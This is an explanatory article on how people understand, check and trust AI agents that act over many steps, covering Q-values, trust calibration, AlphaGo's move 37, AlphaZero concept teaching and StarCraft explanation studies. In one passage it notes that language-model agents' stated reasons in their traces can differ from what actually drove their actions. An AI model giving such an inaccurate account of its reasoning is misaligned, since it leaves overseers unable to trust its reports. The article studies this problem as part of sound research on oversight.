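# How well people can understand, check and correct AI agents that act over many steps

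## What it means to understand an agent that acts over many steps

Sequential decision-making means making a series of decisions in which each one changes the situation for later ones. Examples include playing chess, setting drug doses over a hospital stay, and booking a trip by clicking through websites. An agent is the AI system that makes and carries out these decisions. Most people who depend on agents did not build them. Some are end users, who use an agent or work with it. Stakeholders are a wider group that includes anyone who is responsible for the agent's decisions or is affected by them, such as a doctor or a patient.

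Explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to such people, developed largely around simpler systems. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) trace much of the field's identity to a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. They note that many of the early advances concerned classifiers, which take one input and return one label. An agent that acts over many steps poses problems that a classifier does not, and describing them requires a few terms.

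### States, actions, rewards and policies

A state is the situation the agent faces at a given moment, and an action is what it does in that state. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, that decisions and their consequences span.

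Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. At γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, and at γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

A plan is a sequence of actions that should lead to a goal. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every situation it may meet, including situations that never come up. A trajectory is the series of situations and actions that occurred in one run. An onlooker sees trajectories and has to guess the policy behind them. No one can list all the alternatives the agent passed over, because the number of possible plans grows very fast with the number of steps.

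The Q-value ties these pieces together. It is the agent's estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking a given action in a given situation. In the notation of Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the state, a is the action, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, assuming the agent follows its policy after taking action a. E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. An agent that uses Q-values picks the action with the highest one.

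### A delivery robot that takes the long way round

Suppose that a delivery robot has two routes to a customer. The direct route earns a reward of 10 at step 2, but carries a 30% risk that the robot gets stuck and earns nothing. The detour earns a certain reward of 10 at step 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two values are:

- direct: 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3
- detour: 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29

The detour is the right choice. Now suppose the true risk on the direct route is only 5%, but the robot's model of the town still lists it as 30%. The direct route is actually worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55. The robot still takes the detour, which is now a mistake that lowers its expected reward by 1.26. The two routes are equally good when the risk on the direct route is 19%.

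An observer who sees only the detour cannot tell which case holds, because the robot makes the same moves and delivers the parcel in both. Watching more runs does not help, because the observer never sees what happens on the direct route as long as the robot keeps to the detour. A robot with an accurate risk estimate of 5% and a discount factor of 0.98 would also take the detour (worth 9.41, against 9.31 for the direct route), because that discount factor barely penalises delay. To judge the choice, an observer needs the robot's risk estimate, its discount factor, and independent knowledge of how risky the direct route is.

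When a classifier labels a photograph "cat", a person can check the label by looking at the photograph, and later events don't affect whether it is right. People often explain such labels with feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Researchers have also applied feature attribution to agents, but Baier and colleagues note that it may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. A heat map of the robot's camera image might highlight the direct route, but it would not show the 30% figure, which is where the mistake lies.

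The same gap appears with agents built on language models. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, define success and failure for these agents over the whole trajectory. An agent may carry a false record of its situation from one step to the next, or fail to recover after an error, and no single step then explains the failure. Unlike the robot, language-model agents provide a trace, a record of their steps and stated reasons that the user can read. Chaduvula and colleagues consider traces necessary but insufficient, because the stated reasons are the agent's own report and can differ from what drove its behaviour. They recommend comparing each stated reason with the log of actions and results.

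### What there is to explain

Baier and colleagues distinguish three things one can explain about an agent: its sequence of decisions and the factors that led to it, the algorithm that produces the decisions, and the environment in which the agent acts. The environment here includes the agent's internal model of the world and any differences between that model and reality.

An explanation can describe an agent's reasoning accurately and still leave its user worse informed about whether the agent is right. For the robot, an explanation of the decision sequence might be "the detour is worth 7.29 and the direct route 6.3". This is an accurate account of the robot's calculation, but if the true risk is 5%, it would persuade a listener to accept a mistake. An explanation of the algorithm, which Baier and colleagues intend for more technical users, would describe how the robot computes or learns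 its values, and the algorithm may be faultless. Somebody can find the error only by comparing the 30% risk in the robot's model with the risk on the actual route.

The overview is a conceptual paper and offers no evidence on which object of explanation helps people most. It lists difficulties that hardly arise with single decisions. A plan may contain hundreds or thousands of steps, which makes it hard to communicate. Even the goal may be hard to convey, since it can be a target situation, a reward function, or a requirement on the whole course of events. If the agent changes its plan halfway or meets an event missing from its model, the user needs an account of the change. The agent also has to decide when to explain, because explaining is itself an action it can take or postpone.

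Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they cover. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the whole policy. "It took the detour today because its estimate of the risk was 30%" is a local explanation of the robot's behaviour, while "it goes direct whenever its estimate is below 19%" is a global one. This division is a little too simple for sequences. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), by Baier, Keane and colleagues, reports on a 2024 research seminar where one working group pointed out that an explanation can be narrow or broad both in the number of situations it covers and in the stretch of time. An account of one long delivery run covers a long time but few of the situations the robot could meet. The seminar's organisers thought that explanations of isolated actions miss the sequence, and that summaries of entire policies are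 often too high-level to help.

Intelligibility is how well a given person can work out what an agent is doing, why, and what it will do next, so it varies from person to person. The literature has no settled definition. Qing and colleagues cite one author who equates explainability with the degree to which people can understand a decision, and others who equate it with the degree to which people can consistently predict the result. People can predict a result without understanding the decision, as when a neighbour who has seen twenty detours correctly predicts another without knowing the reason.

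The neighbour has a thin mental model of the robot. A mental model is a person's own picture of how an agent works, which they use to predict its behaviour. One neighbour may think that the robot follows a fixed route, and another that it avoids the direct route because of the risk. They make the same predictions until the council repairs the direct route and the robot's risk estimate falls to 5%. Then only the second neighbour will expect the robot to change course.

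### Trust and reliance

People often have to decide whether to go along with an agent before they understand it. The standard account of how they decide predates today's AI systems. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on trust between people and on automated equipment such as autopilots and industrial controllers. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's decisions.

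Whether people use a machine depends on more than whether they trust it. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have little trust in a system but be obliged to rely on it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do.

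Trust is calibrated when it is high where the agent does well and low where it does badly. Lee and See describe two ways it can be miscalibrated. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and can lead to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust falls short of what the system can do and can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Recent work on AI advice uses narrower terms for the behaviour, with overreliance meaning accepting an incorrect decision and underreliance meaning rejecting a correct one.

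A single overall level of trust, even an accurate one, is of limited use when an agent's competence varies. Lee and See therefore add two properties. Resolution is how closely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. It is poor if a person trusts a robot that is right 60% of the time nearly as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how much that trust depends on the particular function or moment. A dispatcher with highly specific trust might accept the delivery robot's map but question its risk estimates, especially after a night of snow.

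Lee and See name three kinds of information that support trust in automation: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Explanations mostly supply information about process. Lee and See say they study trust because it guides reliance when complexity makes complete understanding impractical, so trust partly substitutes for understanding. An explanation is therefore not good just because it raises trust, since higher trust in a poor agent is worse calibrated.

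### What researchers can measure

The easiest way to test an explanation is to ask people whether they understood it. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that such ratings show users' opinions rather than whether the explanation was useful in practice, and that they may vary with the wording of the questions and the make-up of the sample. They recommend measuring behaviour as well as collecting ratings, partly to identify people who are confident but wrong. Four kinds of behaviour recur in the research: predicting the agent, finding its errors, relying on it appropriately, and performing well together with it.

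**Predicting the agent.** Participants see a situation and say what the agent will do. Gyevnar and Towers list several versions of this test. Asking for the next action is simple, but participants can sometimes guess it, and a single action reveals little about a run of thousands of steps. Asking for the agent's overall goal tests whether participants understand its longer-term behavior, but researchers must train separate agents on different reward functions so that participants have real alternatives to choose from. Asking about sub-goals falls between the two, but there is no agreed way to establish which sub-goal an agent "truly" has. A more probing version is to ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For the delivery robot, the answer is that its risk estimate would have to be below 19%, and a person who can say so understands more than the robot's habit of taking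 detours.

Someone who predicts an agent's actions well may still fail to **find its errors**. For example, they may foresee every detour the robot takes without suspecting that its risk estimate is out of date. Researchers also need a standard for what counts as an error, and the outcome of a single run is a poor one. If the true risk of getting stuck is 5%, going direct is the right decision even on the one run in twenty when the robot gets stuck. In a long run, an early mistake can make every later step look sensible, so it matters whether a study asks participants to notice that something went wrong or to identify the step where it did.

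**Relying on it appropriately.** *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, measures appropriate reliance with two rates: how often people accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions and gets 90 right. A user who accepts all of them scores 100% on the first rate and zero on the second. A user who accepts 81 of the correct decisions and catches 8 of the 10 wrong ones scores 90% and 80%. Which user does better depends on how much harm a wrong decision does, but only the second is telling good decisions from bad. Counting only how often people agree with the agent would hide this difference. Such counts are common, and according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers have used them to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the two are different.

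**Performing well together.** This measures the joint result, such as the score in a shared game or the time to finish a task. Gyevnar and Towers also propose counting conflicts, for instance when the person and agent attempt the same sub-task or block each other's way. Joint performance is closest to what users ultimately care about, but it is the hardest of the four measures to interpret. A team can score well without any explanation, so they recommend a comparison group that receives none. It is just as necessary to measure the person and the agent alone, because when the agent is much stronger, a person may raise the team's score simply by not interfering.

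## Chess and Go: why strong play is hard to follow

Even the best chess and Go players often cannot judge a program's move, because a move is good or bad only in comparison with the alternatives, and there are far too many to examine. In principle, a spectator has everything needed to judge the move, since both players know the rules and see the whole board, and chance plays no part. The delivery robot's mistake, by contrast, lay in a risk estimate that an onlooker could not see.

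### How quickly the alternatives multiply

An agent that can move up, down, left or right at every step has 4 one-step plans, 16 two-step plans, 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ten-step plans and about 1.1 trillion twenty-step plans.

There are even more possible policies, because each one specifies an action for every situation. On a five-by-five grid with four actions in each cell, there are 4²⁵ policies, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Suppose an onlooker watches the agent walk from one corner to the opposite corner in eight steps. The onlooker has seen its action in eight cells. The agent could take any of the four actions in each of the other 17 cells, so 4¹⁷ policies, about 17 billion, would have produced the same walk.

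For chess, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, put the choice at "thirty-odd" moves per turn, with about as many replies to each. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked with similar figures in 1950. He allowed roughly 1,000 possibilities for a move and its reply, and 40 such pairs in a typical game, which gives 1,000⁴⁰ or 10¹²⁰ possible games. A Go board has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white. That makes 3³⁶¹ arrangements, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷², and the computer scientist John Tromp calculated in 2016 that about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ of them are legal positions. (Shannon's figure counts whole games and Tromp's counts single positions, so they do not measure the same thing.)

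An agent can be easy to understand even when it has a huge number of possible policies. The grid has a quadrillion policies, but anyone told that the agent follows "go right until you reach the wall, then go up" can predict its move in every cell. Nobody has found such a short description of strong play in chess or Go. The best move can depend on where a single pawn stands, so a rule of thumb that predicts a program's moves in most positions may fail in the position that decides the game.

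### Checking that a plan works and checking that it is the best

Finding a plan can be extremely hard even without an opponent. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies a simple model of planning in which a list of true-or-false conditions describes the situation. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. The agent knows everything and nothing happens by chance.

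Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (with its square or cube, say), however long the computation takes. Computer scientists generally believe that no method solves all of these problems quickly, though nobody has proved it. Deciding whether there is a plan with no more than a given number of steps is also PSPACE-complete.

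The theorem is about the worst case, so a particular planning problem may still be easy. Bylander also identified families of easy problems, such as those whose actions have no preconditions. The theorem does not imply that plans are hard to read, either. A person can verify a given plan with one small check per action, confirming that its preconditions hold and noting what it changes, and then compare the final situation with the goal.

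Even a small problem can have a very long solution, because the length of the shortest solution can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A puzzle with 20 switches, for example, can have rules that force the player through every combination of on and off, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At one move a second, a reader would need about 12 days to follow the solution.

Checking that a plan is the best is a different task. A reader can refute the claim by finding one better plan, but can't confirm it by trying fifty alternatives and finding none better. Sometimes a reader can confirm it without comparing plans. On the open five-by-five grid, the agent has to go four cells across and four cells up, so every route takes at least eight steps, and a reader who sees an eight-step route knows that none is shorter. Many problems have no lower bound this tight.

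For example, suppose a robot arm has to rearrange several stacks of blocks. Bylander points out that it can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, and anyone can check that this works. It is much harder to establish whether this is the shortest solution. Earlier researchers he cites proved that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the number of blocks grows.

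Even checking whether a plan works is difficult in chess, because the plan has to survive the opponent's replies. If the opponent has 30 possible replies at each of three turns, there are 27,000 sequences of replies, and a line of moves printed under a chess diagram covers only one of them. A reader can play through that line in a minute, but to know whether the plan works, they also have to judge which of the other replies matter.

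### How far ahead people look

People manage by leaving most of the tree of possible moves unexamined. Skipping a branch in this way is called pruning, and Huys and colleagues designed an experiment to find out where people do it. Forty-six volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, each key always led to the same other box and won or lost a fixed amount. On each trial, the volunteers had to earn as much as they could in a set number of moves, from two to eight. With eight moves, there were 256 possible sequences.

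Some moves carried a large loss of 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group. The largest gain was 140 points for everyone. In the group with the 140-point loss, an equally good route always avoided it, so people could ignore everything beyond the loss without lowering their best possible score. In the other groups, ignoring those moves meant a much lower score. In one three-move problem, the best route in the 70-point group went through the loss to the large gain and totaled 50 points, while the best route around the loss totaled minus 20. Someone who stopped calculating at the loss would see the minus 70 but miss the later gain.

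Participants kept cutting their evaluation of a sequence short at large losses, even where this reduced their earnings. They could accept the loss in the short problem but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a longer one. A model in which people evaluate every sequence to its end predicted 77% of their choices. A model with pruning and a learned attraction to boxes that had paid well before predicted 91%. Participants weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but the evidence for pruning remained after Huys and colleagues allowed for this.

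This experiment applies only indirectly to AI agents, because nobody in it was judging another player's plan. Still, it suggests that an onlooker is likely to stop understanding the play at a move that gives something up early for a much later benefit.

People look further ahead with practice. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. It has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for anyone to work through, but it is simple enough to model. Planning depth can't be observed directly, so the researchers wrote a program to imitate individual players. The program scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, looks further along the most promising lines of play, drops the poor ones, and overlooks some patterns at random. They adjusted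 its settings to match each person's moves as closely as possible. For 40 people playing each other, it predicted 41% of the moves not used for the fitting.

The best-fitting settings corresponded to planning four to six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. Thirty people who practised over five sessions gained 90 points on the Elo scale, the chess rating system, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. Van Opheusden and colleagues credit 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Data from 1,000 users of a mobile app showed the same two changes. Players who had 20 seconds per move planned more deeply than players who had 5, but they also overlooked more and played no better.

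The estimated depth of four to six moves may be too high. It exceeds players' own accounts and the results of earlier studies. The program often goes on searching after its choice has settled, which inflates the estimate, and it plans the later moves only loosely. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study within a long-running and unresolved debate about whether experts mainly recognise patterns or mainly look ahead. The two may be hard to separate. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that matter in the game, and someone who recognises patterns faster has time to examine more positions.

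How far ahead people plan also depends on the problem and the person. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) gave people puzzles that required between one and eight steps of planning, and found that their first plans were about as deep as each puzzle required. Newcomers to a game seem to look less far ahead than experts. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) models an expert as searching about five moves ahead, and a newcomer as searching less deeply and valuing positions in a simpler way.

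### Move 37

In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 a few months before. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players call this a shoulder hit. Playing it so far from the edge looked bad for Black, because it let White take solid territory along the side while Black gained influence in the centre, which is harder to turn into points.

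At first, the commentators thought something had gone wrong. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank, 9 dan, took the move for a transmission error, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an account by a computer scientist who was watching. In a Google Arts & Culture story about the AlphaGo documentary, a commentator double-checked his screens while calling it "an original move", and another commentator said he had thought it was a mistake. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a thread on a players' forum, the user Shenoute mentioned comments that the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, and asked whether it was the shoulder hit. Lee left the room for a while and took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, who had never seen a person play the move, was also puzzled but soon called it beautiful.

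AlphaGo won the game. The Future of Life Institute reported that Lee said afterwards he had not felt ahead at any moment, and that he called AlphaGo's play "near perfect". One win is weak evidence that the move itself was good. The difficulty of finding Lee's losing mistake is stronger evidence. After the game, mumps, another user of the forum, noted that neither Lee nor other commentators had so far identified any real error of his, unlike in game one. Expert opinion later settled firmly in the move's favour. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls it "exceptionally strong" and uses it as the main example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked.

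The experts' surprise was therefore a poor test of whether AlphaGo had erred, but they had no better one. AlphaGo lost game four, so real mistakes were possible. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's log of the match, describes a move early in game five that "looked like a mistake" but might have been creative. Observers had learned not to dismiss strange moves, but they still could not tell a brilliant one from a blunder during the game.

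They had trouble even telling who was winning. Near the end of game one, Redmond described the position as "very close", while Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, frowned and shook his head. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* explains that Hassabis knew AlphaGo was winning. Lee then resigned. Hassabis presumably knew from the program's own estimate of its chances. If Redmond had seen that estimate, he would have known who was ahead, but not why.

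### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Go players came to appreciate move 37 by studying it afterwards. Schut and colleagues (preprint 2023, published in PNAS in 2025) tried to make such learning systematic. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and its search uses both to explore continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already found many human chess concepts in the network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have.

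They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions probably call for something that the program learned late in its training. For each position they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines that it rejected. When the network processes a position, it produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations. A concept, in this study, is a list of weights, v, that gives the preferred line a higher score than the rejected one. In simplified notation:

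v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the activations at one point on the preferred line, z⁻ is those at the same depth on a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. With only three activations, for example, if z⁺ were (2, 5, 1) and z⁻ were (2, 3, 4), the weights (0, 1, 0) would give scores of 5 and 3. The condition must hold at every step of the line, so a concept applies to a whole plan rather than a single position. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists of weights can satisfy the condition, and the method uses the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

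Most of the concepts this procedure produced were useless for teaching, and two filters removed them. The teachability filter used a student, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final program in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions, so that it still had the concept to learn. Schut and colleagues trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on others. Concept examples improved its play much more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

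The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with games between human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran both sets through the network and tested which set's activation patterns better reconstructed each concept's weights. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better fit no matter how many patterns they used, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, fewer than 18 would survive both filters. The novelty filter detects what is missing from human games, which may include ideas that grandmasters know but think too risky to play.

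Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, 13 in all. They first solved puzzles unaided. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but with no verbal explanation and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage had about four puzzles per concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

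| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, to a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The position was the same as the grandmaster's, with Black again to move, except that Black's pawn had advanced and left the king less safe. A few moves later, White gave up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White stood better after this exchange, but would have been losing if the pawn had still been on its old square.

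The sequence takes eleven moves, counting both sides, and includes the kind of large loss at which people in the experiment by Huys and colleagues stopped calculating. Grandmasters calculate much further ahead than laboratory volunteers, but this one also missed the idea.

The grandmasters could follow such ideas once they had seen them. One called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Another puzzle on the same concept began with a quiet queen move, and the grandmaster explained in ordinary chess terms that it stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn, and prepared a pawn advance that was "not natural". On new puzzles for this concept, the same player's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four. Yet Schut and colleagues concede that it is not clear exactly what the two positions have in common, so the grandmaster may have learned to recognise something that nobody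 can yet describe.

The scores are less certain than the published statistics suggest. They rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, this mix of rises and falls cannot give a standard error below about 0.3. As a rough check, suppose that teaching had no effect and that rises and falls were equally likely. There would then be about a 5% chance that at least eight of the ten changes were rises.

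A larger problem is that the study had no control group of comparable players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. The grandmasters may have warmed up, or they may have noticed that the natural move was usually wrong in this test and started looking for odd ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they think it is less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. They call the result only a proof of concept. They assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with four puzzles per concept, one set can easily be harder by chance.

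The experiment with the AI student did have a control, another student trained on random positions. A similar control for people would have some grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts. If they improved just as much, the grandmasters would have learned to distrust natural moves in general, rather than the specific concepts.

Another limitation is that the study always counted AlphaZero's move as correct, so the gains measure how much better the grandmasters became at predicting the program. Predicting AlphaZero is the same as playing well when its move is the best one, but a player who reproduced one of its mistakes would also have scored a point. The results therefore don't show whether the grandmasters became any better at noticing when AlphaZero is wrong.

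## StarCraft: predicting an agent and finding its faults

In a real-time strategy game, players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies while their opponents do the same. In StarCraft II, which is popular among AI researchers, players see only part of the map and by one estimate have about 10²⁶ possible actions. Two research groups used much smaller versions of such games to study how well people understand an agent they are watching. A group at the University of Melbourne tested whether explanations help people predict the agent's next action. A group at Oregon State University first studied prediction, then whether people can find errors in an agent's reasoning, which the study of grandmasters and AlphaZero did not test.

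### Answering "why" and "why not" with a causal graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains an agent's actions with a graph of causes and effects. The graph's points are nine quantities in a simplified StarCraft II, such as the numbers of supply depots, barracks and army units. Arrows show which quantities affect which others, and each arrow belongs to one of the agent's four actions. For example, building more supply depots allows a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings and so earns the agent reward.

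The researchers draw the arrows by hand. During training, a program estimates from the agent's recorded experience how much each action changes each quantity.

The program answers "Why did the agent do that?" by following the arrows from the action to the reward. A long chain could overwhelm the reader, so the program reports only the first and last links, which give the action's immediate effect and the goal it serves. It answers "Why didn't it do something else?" by comparing two chains and reporting where they differ.

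Suppose the agent builds a supply depot, and a viewer asks why it did not build barracks. The agent has one depot, two barracks and 22 army units. The program calculates that barracks would have been the better choice if the agent had three depots instead of one and everything else were the same, so its answer mentions only depots. Its explanation is that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

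This wording leaves out the most useful number, the three depots at which barracks become the better choice. A viewer who knew it could say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. The method also assumes that the agent had a good reason for its action, so its explanations are poorly suited to exposing errors. If the agent built the depot by mistake, the program would still trace a chain from depots to victory and present it as the reason.

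The causal model is separate from the agent's policy, so its predictions may not match the agent's actions. Madumal and colleagues tested how often they did. The model predicted the agent's actions correctly 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous movements it could not model well.

### Better predictions without a clear gain in trust

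The Melbourne researchers then recruited 120 people online and divided them into four groups of 30. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing. One group could ask "why" and "why not" questions and read causal explanations. Another received a more detailed version of these explanations, which broke the actions into smaller ones. A third read an older kind of explanation, which named a quantity the action was likely to increase. The last group saw only the clips.

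Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Older kind | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8, so the group without explanations did barely better than that. The averages barely changed when the researchers gave no points for "I don't know". Under that scoring, people with causal explanations got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, against 4.2 for people with none. The causal group did significantly better than both the group given the older kind of explanation and the group given none. The extra detail did not help, and the group given the detailed version did not do significantly better than any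 other group.

Participants also rated the explanations on a five-point scale. Causal explanations scored higher than the older kind by about 0.9 points for completeness, 1.0 for sufficient detail and 0.7 for satisfaction. The difference in how well people felt they understood the agent was only 0.4 points and not significant. People who predicted the agent better were not clearly more confident that they understood it.

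Madumal and colleagues expected better understanding to promote trust. The causal group gave somewhat higher trust ratings, but none of the differences was significant. The researchers suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that the agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent did play poorly, participants were right not to trust it more. The experiment can't settle this because everyone watched the same agent. To test whether explanations help people calibrate their trust, researchers would need to use a strong agent and a weak one and see whether explanations widen the gap in trust between them.

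### Saliency maps and reward bars

People watching full strategy games often miss the events that researchers want to ask about, so the Oregon State group built a simpler game. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes the game. The agent's tank sits in the middle of a map divided into quarters, and at each decision the agent must attack an object in one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

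The researchers tested two kinds of local explanation. A saliency map is a picture of the game in which brighter colours mark the objects that most affect the agent's calculation, a technique that researchers also use with agents that play Atari games. To make one, a program changes a single property of a single object, such as the size of a fort, and recalculates the Q-value:

saliency = |Q after the change − Q before the change|

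For example, if changing a fort's health by 30% moved the Q-value from 50 to 62, that fort's health would have a saliency of 12. The researchers told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

Reward decomposition splits the Q-value into parts, one for each type of reward. This agent had six types, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities:

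Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

A separate neural network estimates each part of the Q-value, and the screen shows each estimate as a bar. Suppose attacking a large fort has a Q-value of 60 and attacking a small one has 50. These totals show only that the agent prefers to attack the large fort. The bars might show that the 60 is made up of 90 points expected from enemy damage and minus 30 from harm to friends, while the 50 is made up of 55 and minus 5.

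None of the 124 participants had taken an AI course or were studying computer science. Ninety-seven had played strategy games for at least ten hours. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. Participants predicted each of the agent's 14 decisions before seeing its choice and any explanation for their group. At the end, they described in writing how the agent worked. The researchers gave full marks to anyone who wrote that it acted consistently, maximised its score, attacked enemies rather than friends, and preferred large, healthy targets.

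People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither, and the published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points out of 100. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than people who did not. If the bars made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 1% of the time. The corresponding figure for saliency maps was 9%, so the evidence that they helped is weaker.

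Reward bars also helped a few participants notice an error in the agent's estimates. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies. During training it had sometimes made random moves, some of which hit friends, and its estimates still included these accidents after the random moves had stopped. Only eight participants noticed the error, and all eight had seen the bars. About half of all participants saw bars, so this would happen by chance roughly once in 256 times.

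The evidence that saliency maps have a special strength is weaker. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen the maps. If the maps made no difference, there would still be about a 15% chance that ten or more of the fifteen had seen them.

A few participants understood a great deal about the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on the experiment, includes the highest-scoring description. The participant who wrote it had seen both explanations and realised that the agent put a positive value on its own destruction, because with little health left it would be able to attack only its allies, which carried a massive penalty.

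The results for prediction were less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. At three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both explanations predicted worst and people who saw neither predicted best. At one of these, a participant who saw no explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Another, who saw both, tried to combine the tank's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and a supposed preference for healthier targets, and chose wrongly. People who saw reward bars also reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only saliency maps.

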